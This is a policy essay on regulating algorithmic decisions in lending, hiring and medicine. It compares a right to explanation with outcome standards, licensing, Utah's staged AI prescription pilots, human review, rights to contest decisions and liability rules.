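Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue in *No right to an explanation* that such a right is usually superfluous, impossible to satisfy or not the best way to secure what its defenders want. They accept that sometimes only an explanation would expose an unjustified decision, but consider these cases too rare and scattered to support a right. This directly challenges Vredenburgh's condition that a right must work better than the alternatives.

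Credit reports support them to some extent. A borrower who can inspect her file may find a false entry without any explanation of the model. Behm's case is harder for them because the problem was in the test, not his data. An audit could in principle compare the scores of applicants with and without bipolar disorder, but an employer would rarely know who has the condition.

Karlan and Kugelberg also object that defenders demand more justification for certain automated decisions than for similar policies elsewhere. The objection is weaker against Vredenburgh and Vaassen, whose arguments apply equally to opaque human institutions.

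In *Explanation and The Right to Explanation*, Elanor Taylor (2023) doubts that automated systems can supply the explanations people want, and recommends judging the systems by their outcomes. Vredenburgh answers that a general description of the rules is often possible even for a complex model, and that where it isn't, this can be a reason to reject the system. If the stakes are high and the system imposes harms or distributes things to which people are entitled, the right to explanation rules out an opaque procedure that leaves them no chance to understand how to comply. If it distributes other benefits, a more abstract explanation may be enough.

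Cordasco and Véliz, writing in the *Journal of Business Ethics* (2026), argue that self-advocacy cannot by itself support a general right to an explanation. An explanation helps people to advocate for themselves only if it is true and someone independent can check it. Cordasco and Véliz argue that this requirement conflicts with accuracy in open-ended decisions, where the decision-maker has to discover the right criteria along the way. A lender with fixed limits on debt and income can state its rule in advance, but a company choosing a new head of research may not be able to. They accept that legality, fairness or trust may require a full explanation in particular cases. Kim and Routledge, in *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*, had already based the right on trust.

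*Accuracy is not all you need!* (2026) proposes that organisations get round the conflict by avoiding AI that largely replaces human decision-making and leaves people to check its outputs. They could still use opaque systems in other roles, even for high-risk decisions, as long as they can explain the decision. This proposal depends heavily on how independent the human judgement is. A loan officer who nearly always follows the system's score can still give reasons, but those reasons may have little to do with why the applicant was refused.

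In lending, at least, the burden of explaining decisions looks tolerable. *A right to explanation for algorithmic credit decisions in the UK* (2025) reports that the United States, Canada, the EU, China and Poland already give credit applicants a right to an explanation in certain circumstances. According to Sargeant (2026), British consumers, by contrast, generally have no right to reasons for a refusal, and a 2025 statute rewrote the safeguards on solely automated decisions. The case for a right to explanation in credit is therefore stronger than the case for a general right. Vredenburgh's position is similar, since she lets the duty to explain vary with the stakes and accepts that explanations are sometimes too burdensome.

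### Whether disclosure is necessary

The practical argument for transparency depends on the claim that no rule can be effective without disclosure. It can be made even if applicants have no individual right to reasons, because a regulator can still demand records.

A ban seems the easiest counterexample to the claim that transparency is a necessary first step. A legislature can forbid courts to use risk scores in bail decisions without anyone knowing how the scores work. An inspector still has to find out whether a court is using one, which may be difficult if the score is part of a larger software package. A public register, a whistleblower or a search of the court's systems would help.

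Strict liability makes an organisation pay for harm it causes even if it was not careless, so a claimant need not show what went wrong inside the system. This works well when the injury is obvious, as when a driverless car hits a pedestrian, who knows that she is hurt and which car hit her. But someone refused a loan cannot prove that she would have repaid it, and may not know that software was involved. She cannot bring a claim without some evidence of both.

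Tests from outside come closest to working without disclosure. For *Are Emily and Greg more employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent American employers matched applications that differed only in the applicant's name, and found that CVs with white-sounding names drew about 50 per cent more callbacks. Vaassen describes a similar idea for AI, a "glass box" that checks a system's inputs and outputs without opening it. People affected can also collect information themselves. *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* describes how workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, got a separate tool, Turkopticon, because they could not share information about jobs on the site itself. The tool exposed badly behaved clients.

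These methods have limits. A lender that checks identities and credit files will reject invented borrowers, so a tester may need its cooperation or a court order. Even then, the test shows how the system treats test cases, not how it has treated real applicants. Journalists and computer scientists partly reconstructed COMPAS, a secret model that American courts use to predict reoffending. However, Busuioc and colleagues quote the conclusion that it may still be biased, "but we can't tell".

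Each of these rules requires someone outside the deployer to learn that a system is in use, or what it does to people. None requires the applicant to receive an explanation or the public to see the code, and an outside test may require no disclosure by the deployer. Information is therefore necessary, but any particular disclosure duty may not be. Defenders of Article 86 have to show why applicants need an explanation, because regulators' need for records doesn't establish that they do.

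### Whether disclosure has to come first

In any single case, information has to come before enforcement, because a regulator cannot fine a lender for conduct it doesn't know about, though an explanation may come much later. American discrimination law, as Vredenburgh describes it, starts with statistics. A federal rule of thumb treats a hiring procedure as suspect if it selects a protected group at 80 per cent or less of the rate for the most successful group. If an employer hires 30 of every 100 men who apply and 21 of every 100 women, the women's rate is 70 per cent of the men's, and the employer then has to justify its procedure.

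The claim that transparency should come first is harder to defend as advice to legislatures. Vredenburgh observes that an explanation can't help anyone overturn a refusal of benefits if there is no appeals process, and that an appeals process is useless to people who don't know whether to appeal. A legislature therefore has good reason to create both at once, as the EU did in the GDPR. Sometimes legal authority even has to come before disclosure, because a regulator can't see a lender's records until it has the power to demand them. If a legislature does start with disclosure, whether it goes further depends on politics as well as on what it has learned.

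One good reason to begin with disclosure is that a legislature will struggle to set a sensible limit on these systems' errors if it doesn't know where they are used or how often they fail. It needs both an inventory of the systems and figures on their results, which deployers could send to a regulator without contacting applicants.

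## The case for regulating results instead of insight

If deployers sent regulators figures on their systems' results, the regulators might not need anyone to explain how the systems work. They could check how often a lender's model refuses people who would have repaid, and whether it makes that mistake more often with one group than another. They could then fine the lender or ban the model, even if nobody, including the developer, could explain any of its refusals.

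### Targets that the public sets

Weinberger (2018), in *Don't Make AI Artificially Stupid in the Name of Transparency*, opposes simplifying AI systems so that people can follow them. According to Quartz's *The case against understanding why AI makes decisions*, a news article on the longer version of his essay, he reasons that people build models with few variables because they have to understand them. Machine learning can use many more variables and sometimes predicts better as a result. Forcing such a model into a form people can understand would lose that advantage.

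He would have society decide what each system is for and what to give up in return, such as how much speed to trade for safety in driverless cars. Companies would then build systems to meet those goals, and the public would judge each system on its whole record instead of investigating individual errors. Quartz mentions cases where this approach is unsuitable, such as when a space agency has lost a satellite and needs to know why.

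A legislature might require lenders to refuse at most 10 per cent of the applicants who would repay. The model in the opening example refused 10 of 80 such applicants, or 12.5 per cent. The lender would have to change the model, but would not have to explain any of the ten refusals.

The argument depends on the complex model being more accurate. Rudin disputes this for bail and parole, and if she is right, a court loses no accuracy by using a model that fits on an index card. Babic and Cohen accept that an interpretable model may be less accurate, and would rather face that trade-off openly than rely on software that supposedly explains an opaque one. A regulator can ask for the measured difference in accuracy in each case.

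### Medicines that work for unknown reasons

The philosopher Alex John London made a more careful version of this argument about medicine in 2019. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still don't know exactly why lithium stabilizes mood. They trust these drugs because experience and trials have shown that they work. Doctors have also made mistakes by relying on theories. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible because they thought this would stop it from returning, until trials proved them wrong. London concludes that a general preference for explainable systems over more accurate ones would harm patients.

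He would have regulators permit each system only for the specific task on which tests had shown it to be accurate. Developers would test it on data from several places and then run a trial comparing it with ordinary care, measuring outcomes that matter to patients. Hospitals would keep checking it afterwards, because patients and treatments change.

One of London's examples shows what insight can add. A neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as lower risk than other patients. The prediction was correct, because hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the extra treatment lowered their risk of dying. But a hospital that used the score to decide whom to send home could have killed some of them. London argues that the network was accurate at predicting deaths under usual care but had not been tested for deciding who needed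 care, so a regulator should license it only for the first use. However, an accuracy test on past patients would have counted the asthma predictions as successes. Researchers found the problem because a simpler model, trained on the same data, had learned the same pattern as a readable rule.

The comparison with drugs has another weakness. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (2025) quotes the objection that drug trial results usually carry over to other patients, whereas a model may do much worse at another hospital in the same city. London's demand for repeated testing at several sites partly answers this objection, though it adds expense.

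A lender can only estimate its wrongful refusals, which makes results harder to measure than in a drug trial. It could get a good estimate by lending to a random sample of the applicants it refuses. If it refuses 2,500 people, lends to 100 of them and 40 repay, about 40 per cent of its refusals were mistakes. The lender would have to bear 60 defaults to learn this, so few lenders would do it unless the law required it.

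### Whether machines face a stricter standard than people

John Zerilli and three co-authors argued in 2019 that many proposals for explainable AI set a standard that human decision-makers don't meet. Like Yampolskiy, they point out that people often make up their reasons afterwards. A loan officer may judge an applicant by her clothes within seconds. Judges have wide discretion over sentences and over which witnesses to believe, and appeal courts seldom overturn their decisions on either. Yet a committee of the British House of Lords said in 2018 that no AI system with a substantial effect on someone's life should operate unless it could fully explain its decisions.

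Zerilli and his co-authors support a right to an explanation, but they object to requiring that it reveal a system's inner workings, since nobody requires this of a judge. They would accept the sort of reason people give each other, such as that a driver would have qualified for the cheapest insurance if she had done no more than 10 per cent of her driving at night. For high-stakes decisions, they would also regularly check whether the decision-maker, human or machine, does the job properly. These checks should be stricter when the stakes are higher, though they would hold machines to a higher standard than people if machines became much more accurate and less biased.

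Uwe Peters replied that this comparison leaves out what people do after they give a reason. Some writers who consider people as opaque as machines cite an experiment in which participants chose the more attractive of two photographed faces. The researchers secretly swapped the pictures and asked them to justify their choice. Most did not notice and gave reasons for preferring the face they had rejected. But when they chose again later, they tended to pick the face they had defended. In a similar experiment on political opinions, the altered views lasted at least a week, especially among people who had given reasons for them.

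Peters infers that people who state a reason commit themselves to acting on it, partly because others will criticise them if they don't. A judge who relied on ethnicity but mistakenly cited age would feel some pressure to decide by age in future. Explanation software has no such effect on the model it describes. If a model that predicts reoffending relies on ethnicity, and the software attributes a prediction to age because the two are correlated in the data, the explanation will stay wrong until a programmer corrects it.

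The reply refutes the claim that people are never more transparent than machines, which is all Peters intends. He knows of no study that compares how well the two kinds of explanation predict later decisions. The face experiment also shows people sticking to a choice they never made, so stating a reason may make a decision-maker more consistent without making them more accurate. A loan officer who invents "short employment" as a reason and then applies it consistently gives later applicants a rule they can plan around, but this doesn't help the applicant already refused.

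A regulator that judges results can leave this dispute open, because it can measure people and machines in the same way. If loan officers refuse 18 of 80 applicants who would have repaid and the model refuses 10, the regulator knows that the model does better on that measure, however either's decisions are explained.

### Setting a limit on results

An outcome standard is a legal limit on results. To write one, a legislature has to choose which decisions to count, how to measure them, where to set the limit and what happens to a deployer that crosses it.

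The four-fifths rule, the American rule of thumb that Vredenburgh describes, uses the impact ratio, which is the lower selection rate divided by the higher one. If an employer's software selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women for interview, the ratio is 0.40/0.50 = 0.8. The rule comes from guidelines that federal agencies adopted in 1978, which treat only ratios below four-fifths as suspect, so this employer just passes. It would fail if it had selected 39 women. Vredenburgh's summary differs slightly because it would also count a ratio of exactly 0.8 as suspect. New York City's hiring law uses the impact ratio in its bias audits too.

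An employer that fails the test can still justify the procedure by showing that it is related to the job and necessary for the business, but a challenger may then win by pointing to an equally good method that excludes fewer women. The guidelines accept statistical evidence that high scorers do the job better, so even this stage may not require anyone to explain how the software works. The rule still has to be enforced, and an executive order of April 2025 made such cases a low priority for federal agencies, although applicants can still sue.

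The ratio is a rule of thumb partly because it does not account for the number of applicants. Selection rates of 50 per cent for men and 40 per cent for women give a ratio of 0.8 whatever the size of the groups. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six with 100 men and 100 women, but less than once in 100,000 times with 1,000 of each.

The impact ratio also depends on whether one counts successes or failures. If a landlord's software accepts 99 of 100 men and 95 of 100 women, the ratio of acceptance rates is about 0.96, which looks harmless, but the software rejects women five times as often as men.

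### Who chooses the measure

Reasonable measures can conflict. Suppose 80 of 100 applicants in one group would repay a loan, and 60 of 100 in another. A model that predicted repayment perfectly would approve exactly those people, but its impact ratio would be 60/80 = 0.75, so it would fail the four-fifths test. To pass, the lender would have to lend to four people in the second group who would default, or refuse five in the first who would repay. Zerilli and his co-authors point out that such conflicts limit human decision-makers as much as software.

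Somebody therefore has to decide which measure matters more. Weinberger wants the public to decide, but a public target leaves many choices to engineers. *Fast or Accurate?* (Cooper and Levy, 2022) examines the trade-off between speed and accuracy in driverless cars. A car that spends longer identifying an object will be right more often but has less time to brake. A legislature that sets a maximum number of deaths per million miles has not said how to balance speed against accuracy, and different balances might endanger different people.

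The people who make these choices can explain them, even if nobody can explain the model. In *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automated Decision Tools*, Strandburg (2019) compares developing decision criteria to rulemaking by a government agency. She argues that information about a tool's design, function and use can serve many of the same purposes as explanation does in rulemaking. A lender could, for instance, publish why it treats one wrongful default as being as harmful as five wrongful refusals. Regulating results therefore makes transparency about these choices more important.

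### Approval before use

A limit on results usually takes effect after a system has begun to make decisions, when it may already have harmed people. In *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), the lawyer Andrew Tutt proposed an American agency that could keep some algorithms off the market until trials showed they were safe and effective. His model is the Food and Drug Administration. In 1938, after a poisonous medicine had killed about 100 people, Congress gave it the power to review new drugs for safety before sale. Tutt's agency would sort algorithms by how predictable they are and how much harm they could do. It would set performance standards for some, require disclosure for others, and require approval before sale only for the most dangerous.

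Gianclaudio Malgieri and Pasquale go further in *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence* (2024). They would presume high-risk systems unlawful until the developer obtained a licence. Developers would first assess their own systems and, if the risk was high, apply to a regulator such as a data protection authority. Each developer would then have to show that its system was not discriminatory, manipulative, unfair or inaccurate, and that the system's purpose and legal basis were legitimate.

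Licensing mainly changes who bears the burden of proof. If the evidence is inconclusive, a lender may keep using its model under an ordinary discrimination law, but could not use it under a licensing law. A licence depends on a system's purpose as well as its results, so even a perfectly accurate system could be refused one. The EU's AI Act also requires an assessment before high-risk systems go on sale, but it lets most developers of the systems listed in Annex III do the assessment themselves.

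Licensing delays good systems as well as bad ones, and it is awkward to apply to software that changes. A lender that retrains its model every month would need 12 approvals a year unless its licence covered some changes in advance. The FDA already lets makers of AI medical devices obtain clearance for a plan of future modifications.

### Permission in stages

Utah has tried an approach between a licence and free use. On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health announced a state-authorised pilot in which AI issues first prescriptions for acne. Patients answer a questionnaire and scan their faces from five angles, and after 10 to 15 minutes the app produces a treatment plan and, if appropriate, a prescription. Under the plan described in ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), physicians check the system less as it builds up a record.

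| Stage | Patients | What physicians do | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two independently approve every prescription before the patient gets it | Four weeks |
| 2 | Up to 500 | One reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | Eight weeks |
| 3 | Later patients | One reviews a 10 per cent sample each month, and every case with an escalation or side effect | Not stated |

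To reach the next stage, the company needs at least 95 per cent agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. These are tests of results, and the company doesn't have to show why the software recommended one cream over another.

The state also limits the harm that a mistake could do. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the system can prescribe only low-risk skin treatments. It must block or refer patients who are under 18, are pregnant or breastfeeding, or have severe acne. The company must report a severe adverse event or critical failure within 24 hours, and physicians then go back to reviewing every case. The company can propose its own benchmarks, but the office and the relevant licensing agency must approve them. The office's 12-month agreement with Nolla, *Agreement Between the Office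 of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), bars the company from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for medical harm that the system causes.

The tests measure how often the software agrees with physicians, but not whether the patient's skin improves. London would want a trial that measured the improvement. A score of 95 per cent also treats all disagreements alike, so five trivial differences over the strength of a cream count the same as five missed allergies. The state partly corrects for this by separately requiring the system to catch every case it must block or refer.

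Rare harms can also go unnoticed when few patients have been treated. If a treatment seriously injures one patient in 1,000, there is about a 61 per cent chance that none of the first 500 patients will be injured. If none of 100 patients is injured, the true injury rate could still be nearly 3 per cent. Staged permission can therefore help regulators catch common faults early, but they need continued reporting to catch rare ones. Accepting that uncertainty is sensible for acne creams but much less so for bail decisions.

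Utah sets stricter thresholds for a pilot in which Legion Health's system renews existing psychiatric prescriptions. The state's Department of Commerce requires the system to agree with physicians in more than 98 per cent of the first 250 requests and more than 99 per cent of the next 1,000.

A third company, Doctronic, renews prescriptions for chronic conditions. In an April letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected that the state had been late in telling it about the agreement. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program* reports that the board strongly recommended suspending the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that each agreement is a controlled test of safety and governance.

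The state has since tightened the test. Doctronic's system could originally advance after 250 prescriptions in total, so 240 renewals of blood pressure pills and ten of another kind of medicine would have let it advance for both. It now needs 250 prescriptions in each group of medicines.

### Harms that averages hide

That change deals with a general weakness of regulation by results. *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* argues that a fall in total deaths would not make driverless cars acceptable if many more schoolchildren died. Suppose human drivers in a region kill 100 people a year, five of them schoolchildren, and driverless cars would kill 60, including 15 schoolchildren. Total deaths would fall by 40 per cent, but deaths among schoolchildren would triple.

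A regulator can set a separate limit for schoolchildren, but only if it thinks of them in advance or looks for patterns in the records. It cannot set a limit for every group. Dividing 10,000 loan applicants by sex, five age bands, six ethnic groups and 20 districts produces 1,200 groups of about eight people each, too few to measure an error rate. Knowing how the model works can help the regulator decide where to look. If the model relies heavily on unbroken employment, for example, the regulator might start with people who left work to care for relatives.

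### What a good average means for one person

A loan applicant who would have repaid may not accept "our model is right 85 per cent of the time" as a reason for turning her down. Defenders of outcome standards can answer that every method makes mistakes, and that a less accurate loan officer would have been more likely to refuse her wrongly. That is a good reason to choose the model before anyone applies, but it doesn't help her find out whether the lender made a mistake in her case or get it corrected.

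The comparison with medicine is weakest here. A patient usually takes a drug for her own benefit and can refuse it, whereas a lender rejects an applicant to protect itself. Medicine also involves deciding who gets scarce treatment, and *“Just” accuracy?* (2022) argues that procedural fairness demands explainability in those decisions, though it considers London's points about medical uncertainty relevant.

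*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) considers decisions to withdraw treatment that doctors expect to fail. Families often dispute these decisions because nobody has made clear whether doctors are stopping the treatment because they think it cannot work or because they are rationing it. Better predictions may partly make up for a system's opacity. But a family told that the patient has a 2 per cent chance of survival still doesn't know whether the hospital would continue treatment if it had more beds.

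### Bans

Lawmakers ban some uses of AI however good the results are. Article 5 of the AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, forbids several practices. It bans systems that infer emotions at work or in schools, except for medical or safety reasons, and systems that use only a profile or personality traits to predict whether someone will commit a crime. An employer cannot make a banned emotion detector lawful by proving that it is 99 per cent accurate or by explaining exactly how it works.

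Regulators still have to establish facts to enforce a ban. The ban on predicting crime does not cover software that supports a human assessment already based on objective facts linked to a crime, so an inspector has to find out what the police relied on. The Act bans social scoring, which rates people on their behaviour or personality over time, only where it leads to unfavourable treatment that is disproportionate, unjustified or unrelated to the setting the data came from. To apply that test, a regulator must know how the organisation treated people and something about why.

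### Who has to see the results

Any outcome standard depends on what deployers report. Utah's companies file monthly reports, and the state publishes the agreements that list what the reports must contain. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says it checks the key figures itself, and independent auditors examine decision logs after the company has removed patients' identities.

Such checks are necessary because a deployer can improve its figures without treating people better. An employer whose software fails the four-fifths test at the interview stage could interview more women and then reject them, which would raise the interview ratio without changing the number of women hired. A regulator would miss this if it received only the ratio, but could see it in records of every stage.

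The records needed to regulate results sometimes do not exist. American law generally forbids lenders to ask about race on applications for credit other than mortgages, so regulators have had to estimate it from surnames and addresses. Likewise, California would have to add error rates to its risk assessments before it could enforce a limit on those rates.

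## The case for giving people power to challenge decisions

A lender can meet every legal limit on its error rates and still refuse a woman a loan because her file gives the wrong start date for her job. Some writers think the law should above all give her the power to get that decision changed and to recover any losses it caused. On this view, she needs information only to the extent that it helps her do these things.

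In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) make the legal case for a right to challenge AI decisions. American proposals at the time relied mainly on checks of whole systems, such as audits. Kaminski and Urban wanted an individual right as well, modelled on due process, the principle that people should get notice and a hearing before they lose something important.

Rights to challenge decisions differ in two ways. First, a law may spell out the procedure, or it may simply declare that people can contest decisions and leave the details to others. Second, it may provide only a process, or it may also set grounds on which a challenge should succeed. American law on disputed credit card charges spells out the procedure. The cardholder has 60 days to dispute a charge in writing, and the card company must acknowledge the letter within 30 days and resolve the dispute within two billing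 cycles, or 90 days at most. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right to contest a decision but does not say what would make a challenge succeed.

### What a working procedure contains

Suppose a lender refuses a loan to an applicant whose file says she started her job four months ago, when she started four years ago. The lender has to tell her about the refusal and how to challenge it. She needs a recognised ground for the challenge, such as a false entry, and a reviewer with the authority to change the decision while the loan is still of use to her. If she is right, the lender should decide again using the correct facts. Somebody should then find out where the wrong date came from, because if an employment database contains the same error in 600 other files, correcting only hers would not help those people.

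*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) describes what happens when parts of this procedure are missing. An applicant may get no reason for the refusal, or a reason she cannot check. She may have evidence but nowhere to submit it, or face a reviewer who follows no stated criteria. She may win her challenge and find that nobody has corrected the record.

The stages require different information, and most of them don't require anyone to understand the model.

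| Stage | Information needed | Information not needed |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | That the lender refused her, that it used software, and how to challenge the decision | How the model works |
| Grounds | The facts the lender relied on, and which of them mattered | The code or the full list of weights |
| Review | Her file, her evidence and the lender's lending criteria | An account of the model's inner workings, if the error is in the file |
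| Deadline | The date of the decision and the last day for a reply | Anything about the model |
| Remedy | The decision on the corrected facts, and what the refusal cost her | Why the error occurred |
| Repair | The lender's records of similar errors and, if the model is at fault, access to it | Any understanding of the model on her part |

### Which information helps a challenge

A list of the model's weights, the numbers that determine how much each input counts, would help her least. It might show that length of employment counts heavily, but it wouldn't show that the lender had recorded hers wrongly. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in February 2025 that, under the GDPR, merely sending someone an algorithm is not a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation. The court suggested that a company could tell the person how much different data would have changed the result.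 SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations* reports that the explanation must enable the person to challenge the decision as well as understand it.

The court's suggestion resembles the "counterfactual explanation" that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017). This is a statement of how the facts would have had to differ for the result to change. In their example, a lender tells an applicant that it refused her loan because she earned £30,000 a year and would have approved it at £45,000. The lender can find such a statement by varying the inputs until the result changes, so it doesn't have to explain how the model works inside.

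Wachter and colleagues thought this would help people find errors. The GDPR lets people correct inaccurate data, but Wachter and colleagues read it as not requiring a lender to say which entries influenced a decision, so an applicant might have to check tens of thousands of them. If she learns that her income was decisive, she can check that entry first.

However, many counterfactuals can be true of the same refusal. The applicant with the wrong start date might have got the loan if the file had shown four years in her job, or if she had earned £3,000 more. Software that looks for the smallest change might report only the change in income. That would be true, and useful if she wanted to reapply, but it would not lead her to the error.

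*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) distinguishes people who regard a decision as correct and seek "recourse", a better result next time, from people who contest it as incorrect. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, argue that a single counterfactual will therefore rarely serve both purposes. A loan applicant who wants to reapply needs to know about things she can change, such as her savings, but to show discrimination she needs to know whether the lender would have accepted her if she had been of another race or age.

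The lender has little reason to volunteer that information, and even an honest lender would struggle to provide all of it. Huang and Grote point out that a model might still reject an applicant if she were white, or if she were a man, but accept her if she were a white man. The lender would therefore have to test combinations, and there are 1,023 of them for ten protected characteristics with only one alternative each.

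Huang and Grote would instead let decision subjects try a limited number of changes on the model themselves. Stewart proposes a similar right in more detail, with up to 50 tests on the version of the model that made the decision. In one of Stewart's examples, Maria, who is 58, scores 0.42 in a hiring system that requires 0.60. When she changes only her graduation year, from 1991 to 2011, her score rises to 0.71. The employer would then have to justify the difference. A dishonest employer could make the system behave better in tests than in real use, so Stewart wants regulators to make unannounced checks.

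If the problem is a wrong date, a plain statement of the facts the lender relied on is much more useful. The applicant would read "four months in current job" and send in an old payslip. American refusal notices come close to this. They give up to four specific reasons, according to *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019). The official interpretation quoted in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. But a notice that gives only "length of employment" as a reason doesn't reveal the wrong date, so the applicant may assume that the lender has the right one and considers four years too short.

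### Whether human review works

Laws that let people challenge automated decisions often send the challenge to a human reviewer. The EU's Consumer Credit Directive gives borrowers a right to human intervention whenever a lender uses automated processing of personal data to assess their creditworthiness. They can ask for a clear explanation, give their own view and request a review of the decision. These rules apply from 20 November 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2023/2225* (2023). Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, this right covers cases where a loan officer makes the final decision with the help of a score. But the lender reviews its own decision, and the borrower has no guarantee of a different answer.

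Wachter and colleagues describe four forms that a challenge under the GDPR could take. A person could make a new decision, either ignoring the model or considering its assessment. The model could also make the new decision, either after a person checks the data or with no human involvement. If a person makes the new decision, it is no longer solely automated, so the applicant loses her Article 22 safeguards against it.

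In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) doubts that human reviewers offer much protection. Green surveyed 41 policies, including laws and guidance documents. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machines, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful" without defining the word precisely. Green compared these policies with research on how people use algorithmic advice and concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies ask.

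Some officials trust the software too much. Police in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. Others overrule it at the wrong times. American judges frequently detained defendants whom a risk assessment had recommended for release, and they often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Training reduces excessive trust but does not eliminate it. But Green also cites a study in which child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their system's errors.

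Green also argues that these policies give a false sense of security, which is the false-belief argument applied to human review instead of disclosure. In 2016, for example, the Wisconsin Supreme Court acknowledged concerns about COMPAS, a secret model that predicts reoffending, but let judges use it in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It did so partly because it believed that people would remain in control. Critics of disclosure have little evidence this direct that it reassures people into asking for less. Still, this is a single case, and the court might have allowed COMPAS anyway.

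Human oversight can also shift blame onto junior staff. After police in Detroit arrested the wrong man because of a faulty facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy investigative work. Green holds the chief and the software companies more responsible, because they chose to deploy a system known to be inaccurate on Black faces.

Most of Green's evidence concerns people who see a prediction and decide whether to trust it. Someone who reviews a challenge may have better information, such as the applicant's payslip. The reviewer can then correct an entry from four months to four years and run the model again without judging how good the model is. Green also expects review on request to do little good, but bases this largely on the same research about overriding predictions. Human review is therefore more promising for errors of fact than for complaints that the model misjudged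 a correct file. Green would require government agencies to produce evidence that their proposed oversight works, and to get public approval, before they adopt an algorithm.

### How often challenges succeed

Stewart collected 168 legal and regulatory cases from 2012 to 2025 about algorithmic decisions, and 120 of them had ended. Challengers had at least some access to evidence about the system in 109 of the 120, and they succeeded in 101 of those, or 93 per cent. They had no such access in the other 11 and succeeded in only one. In four of those 11 cases, the challengers had received a detailed explanation but still lost.

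These figures are weak evidence of an ordinary borrower's chances. Lawyers tend not to take cases they cannot prove, and a strong case may be more likely both to persuade a court to order access and to succeed. Stewart coded every case alone, and the totals differ slightly between tables. In borderline cases, Stewart classed challengers as having partial access if they could make a specific, testable claim about the system, which probably put some of the stronger cases in that group. Success included settlements of at least $50,000 and formal findings by regulators, which are different from getting a loan application corrected. Stewart accepts that the data cannot show that access causes success.

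Access to evidence did not help challengers when the law gave them no claim. In six cases against online platforms, challengers had full access and still lost. Stewart attributes these losses to an American statute that shields platforms from liability.

### Compensation

A decision may be corrected too late to prevent a loss. Suppose a lender wrongly refuses an applicant in the EU a loan of 10,000 euros at 9 per cent, and she borrows the money elsewhere at 19 per cent before the refusal is reversed. She pays about 1,000 euros more in interest in the first year. To recover this under ordinary negligence law, she would generally have to prove that the lender was careless and that its carelessness caused the refusal, though the lender holds most of the evidence.

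A legislature can reverse the burden of proof, so that the lender has to show it acted properly. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) says that the operator of an AI system should have to demonstrate that its decision was fair. A lender with poor records would then tend to lose, so lenders would have a reason to keep good ones.

No-fault compensation, or strict liability, goes further, but the law would still have to define what counts as a wrong decision. That is easy when a file contains a false date, but much harder when the file is correct and the model's prediction about the applicant is wrong. In the opening example, ten of the 25 people the lender refused would have repaid, but no court could identify them.

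The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in September 2022. It would have eased claimants' burden of proof, let courts request evidence from AI providers and presumed causation under certain conditions, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*. The European Parliament's internal market committee considered it premature and unnecessary, according to the Parliament's *AI liability directive*. The Commission announced in its February 2025 work programme that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement", IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration* reported. The formal withdrawal notice appeared on 6 October 2025, according to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025).

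As Maastricht University's *The Withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive* notes, the EU did adopt a companion law, the Product Liability Directive, in October 2024. It makes manufacturers liable for defective products, including software, without proof of fault, and it covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026. But it compensates for injury, damaged property and lost data, not for purely financial loss or discrimination, so it would not help the applicant.

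She has a better chance under Article 82 of the GDPR, which entitles people to compensation for damage caused by a breach of the regulation, unless the organisation proves it was in no way responsible. A false date in her file may be a breach, but a prediction made in good faith that turns out to be wrong probably is not.

### Who challenges, and what single cases miss

Many people with good grounds for a challenge never make one. Green observes that a right to human review puts the burden on individuals after the harm has occurred, and that many lack the means or knowledge to use it. Suppose a lender wrongly refuses 1,000 people, 30 of them challenge the decision, and 24 succeed. Although 80 per cent of the challenges succeed, 976 people are still wrongly refused. Those who challenge are also likely to have more time, money or education than those who don't.

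A successful challenge can help people who never complained if it leads to a repair. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* argues that a dispute over one government AI decision can uncover systemic errors and save money in the long run. A private lender may still prefer to correct only the complainant's file, so the law would have to require it to search for the same error in other files and reopen those decisions. If lenders also had to report the grounds of successful challenges, a regulator could check whether they had corrected the error elsewhere.

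Individual challenges are much less likely to reveal a harm that appears only across many cases. If a lender refuses 35 of every 100 women and 20 of every 100 men with the same repayment record, each woman's refusal may look reasonable on review. Conversely, Huang and Grote note that a model that performs equally well for different groups may still discriminate against an individual. Audits therefore cannot replace individual challenges either. As Stewart points out, an applicant cannot use an average disparity of 3 per cent to show that her own refusal was wrong.

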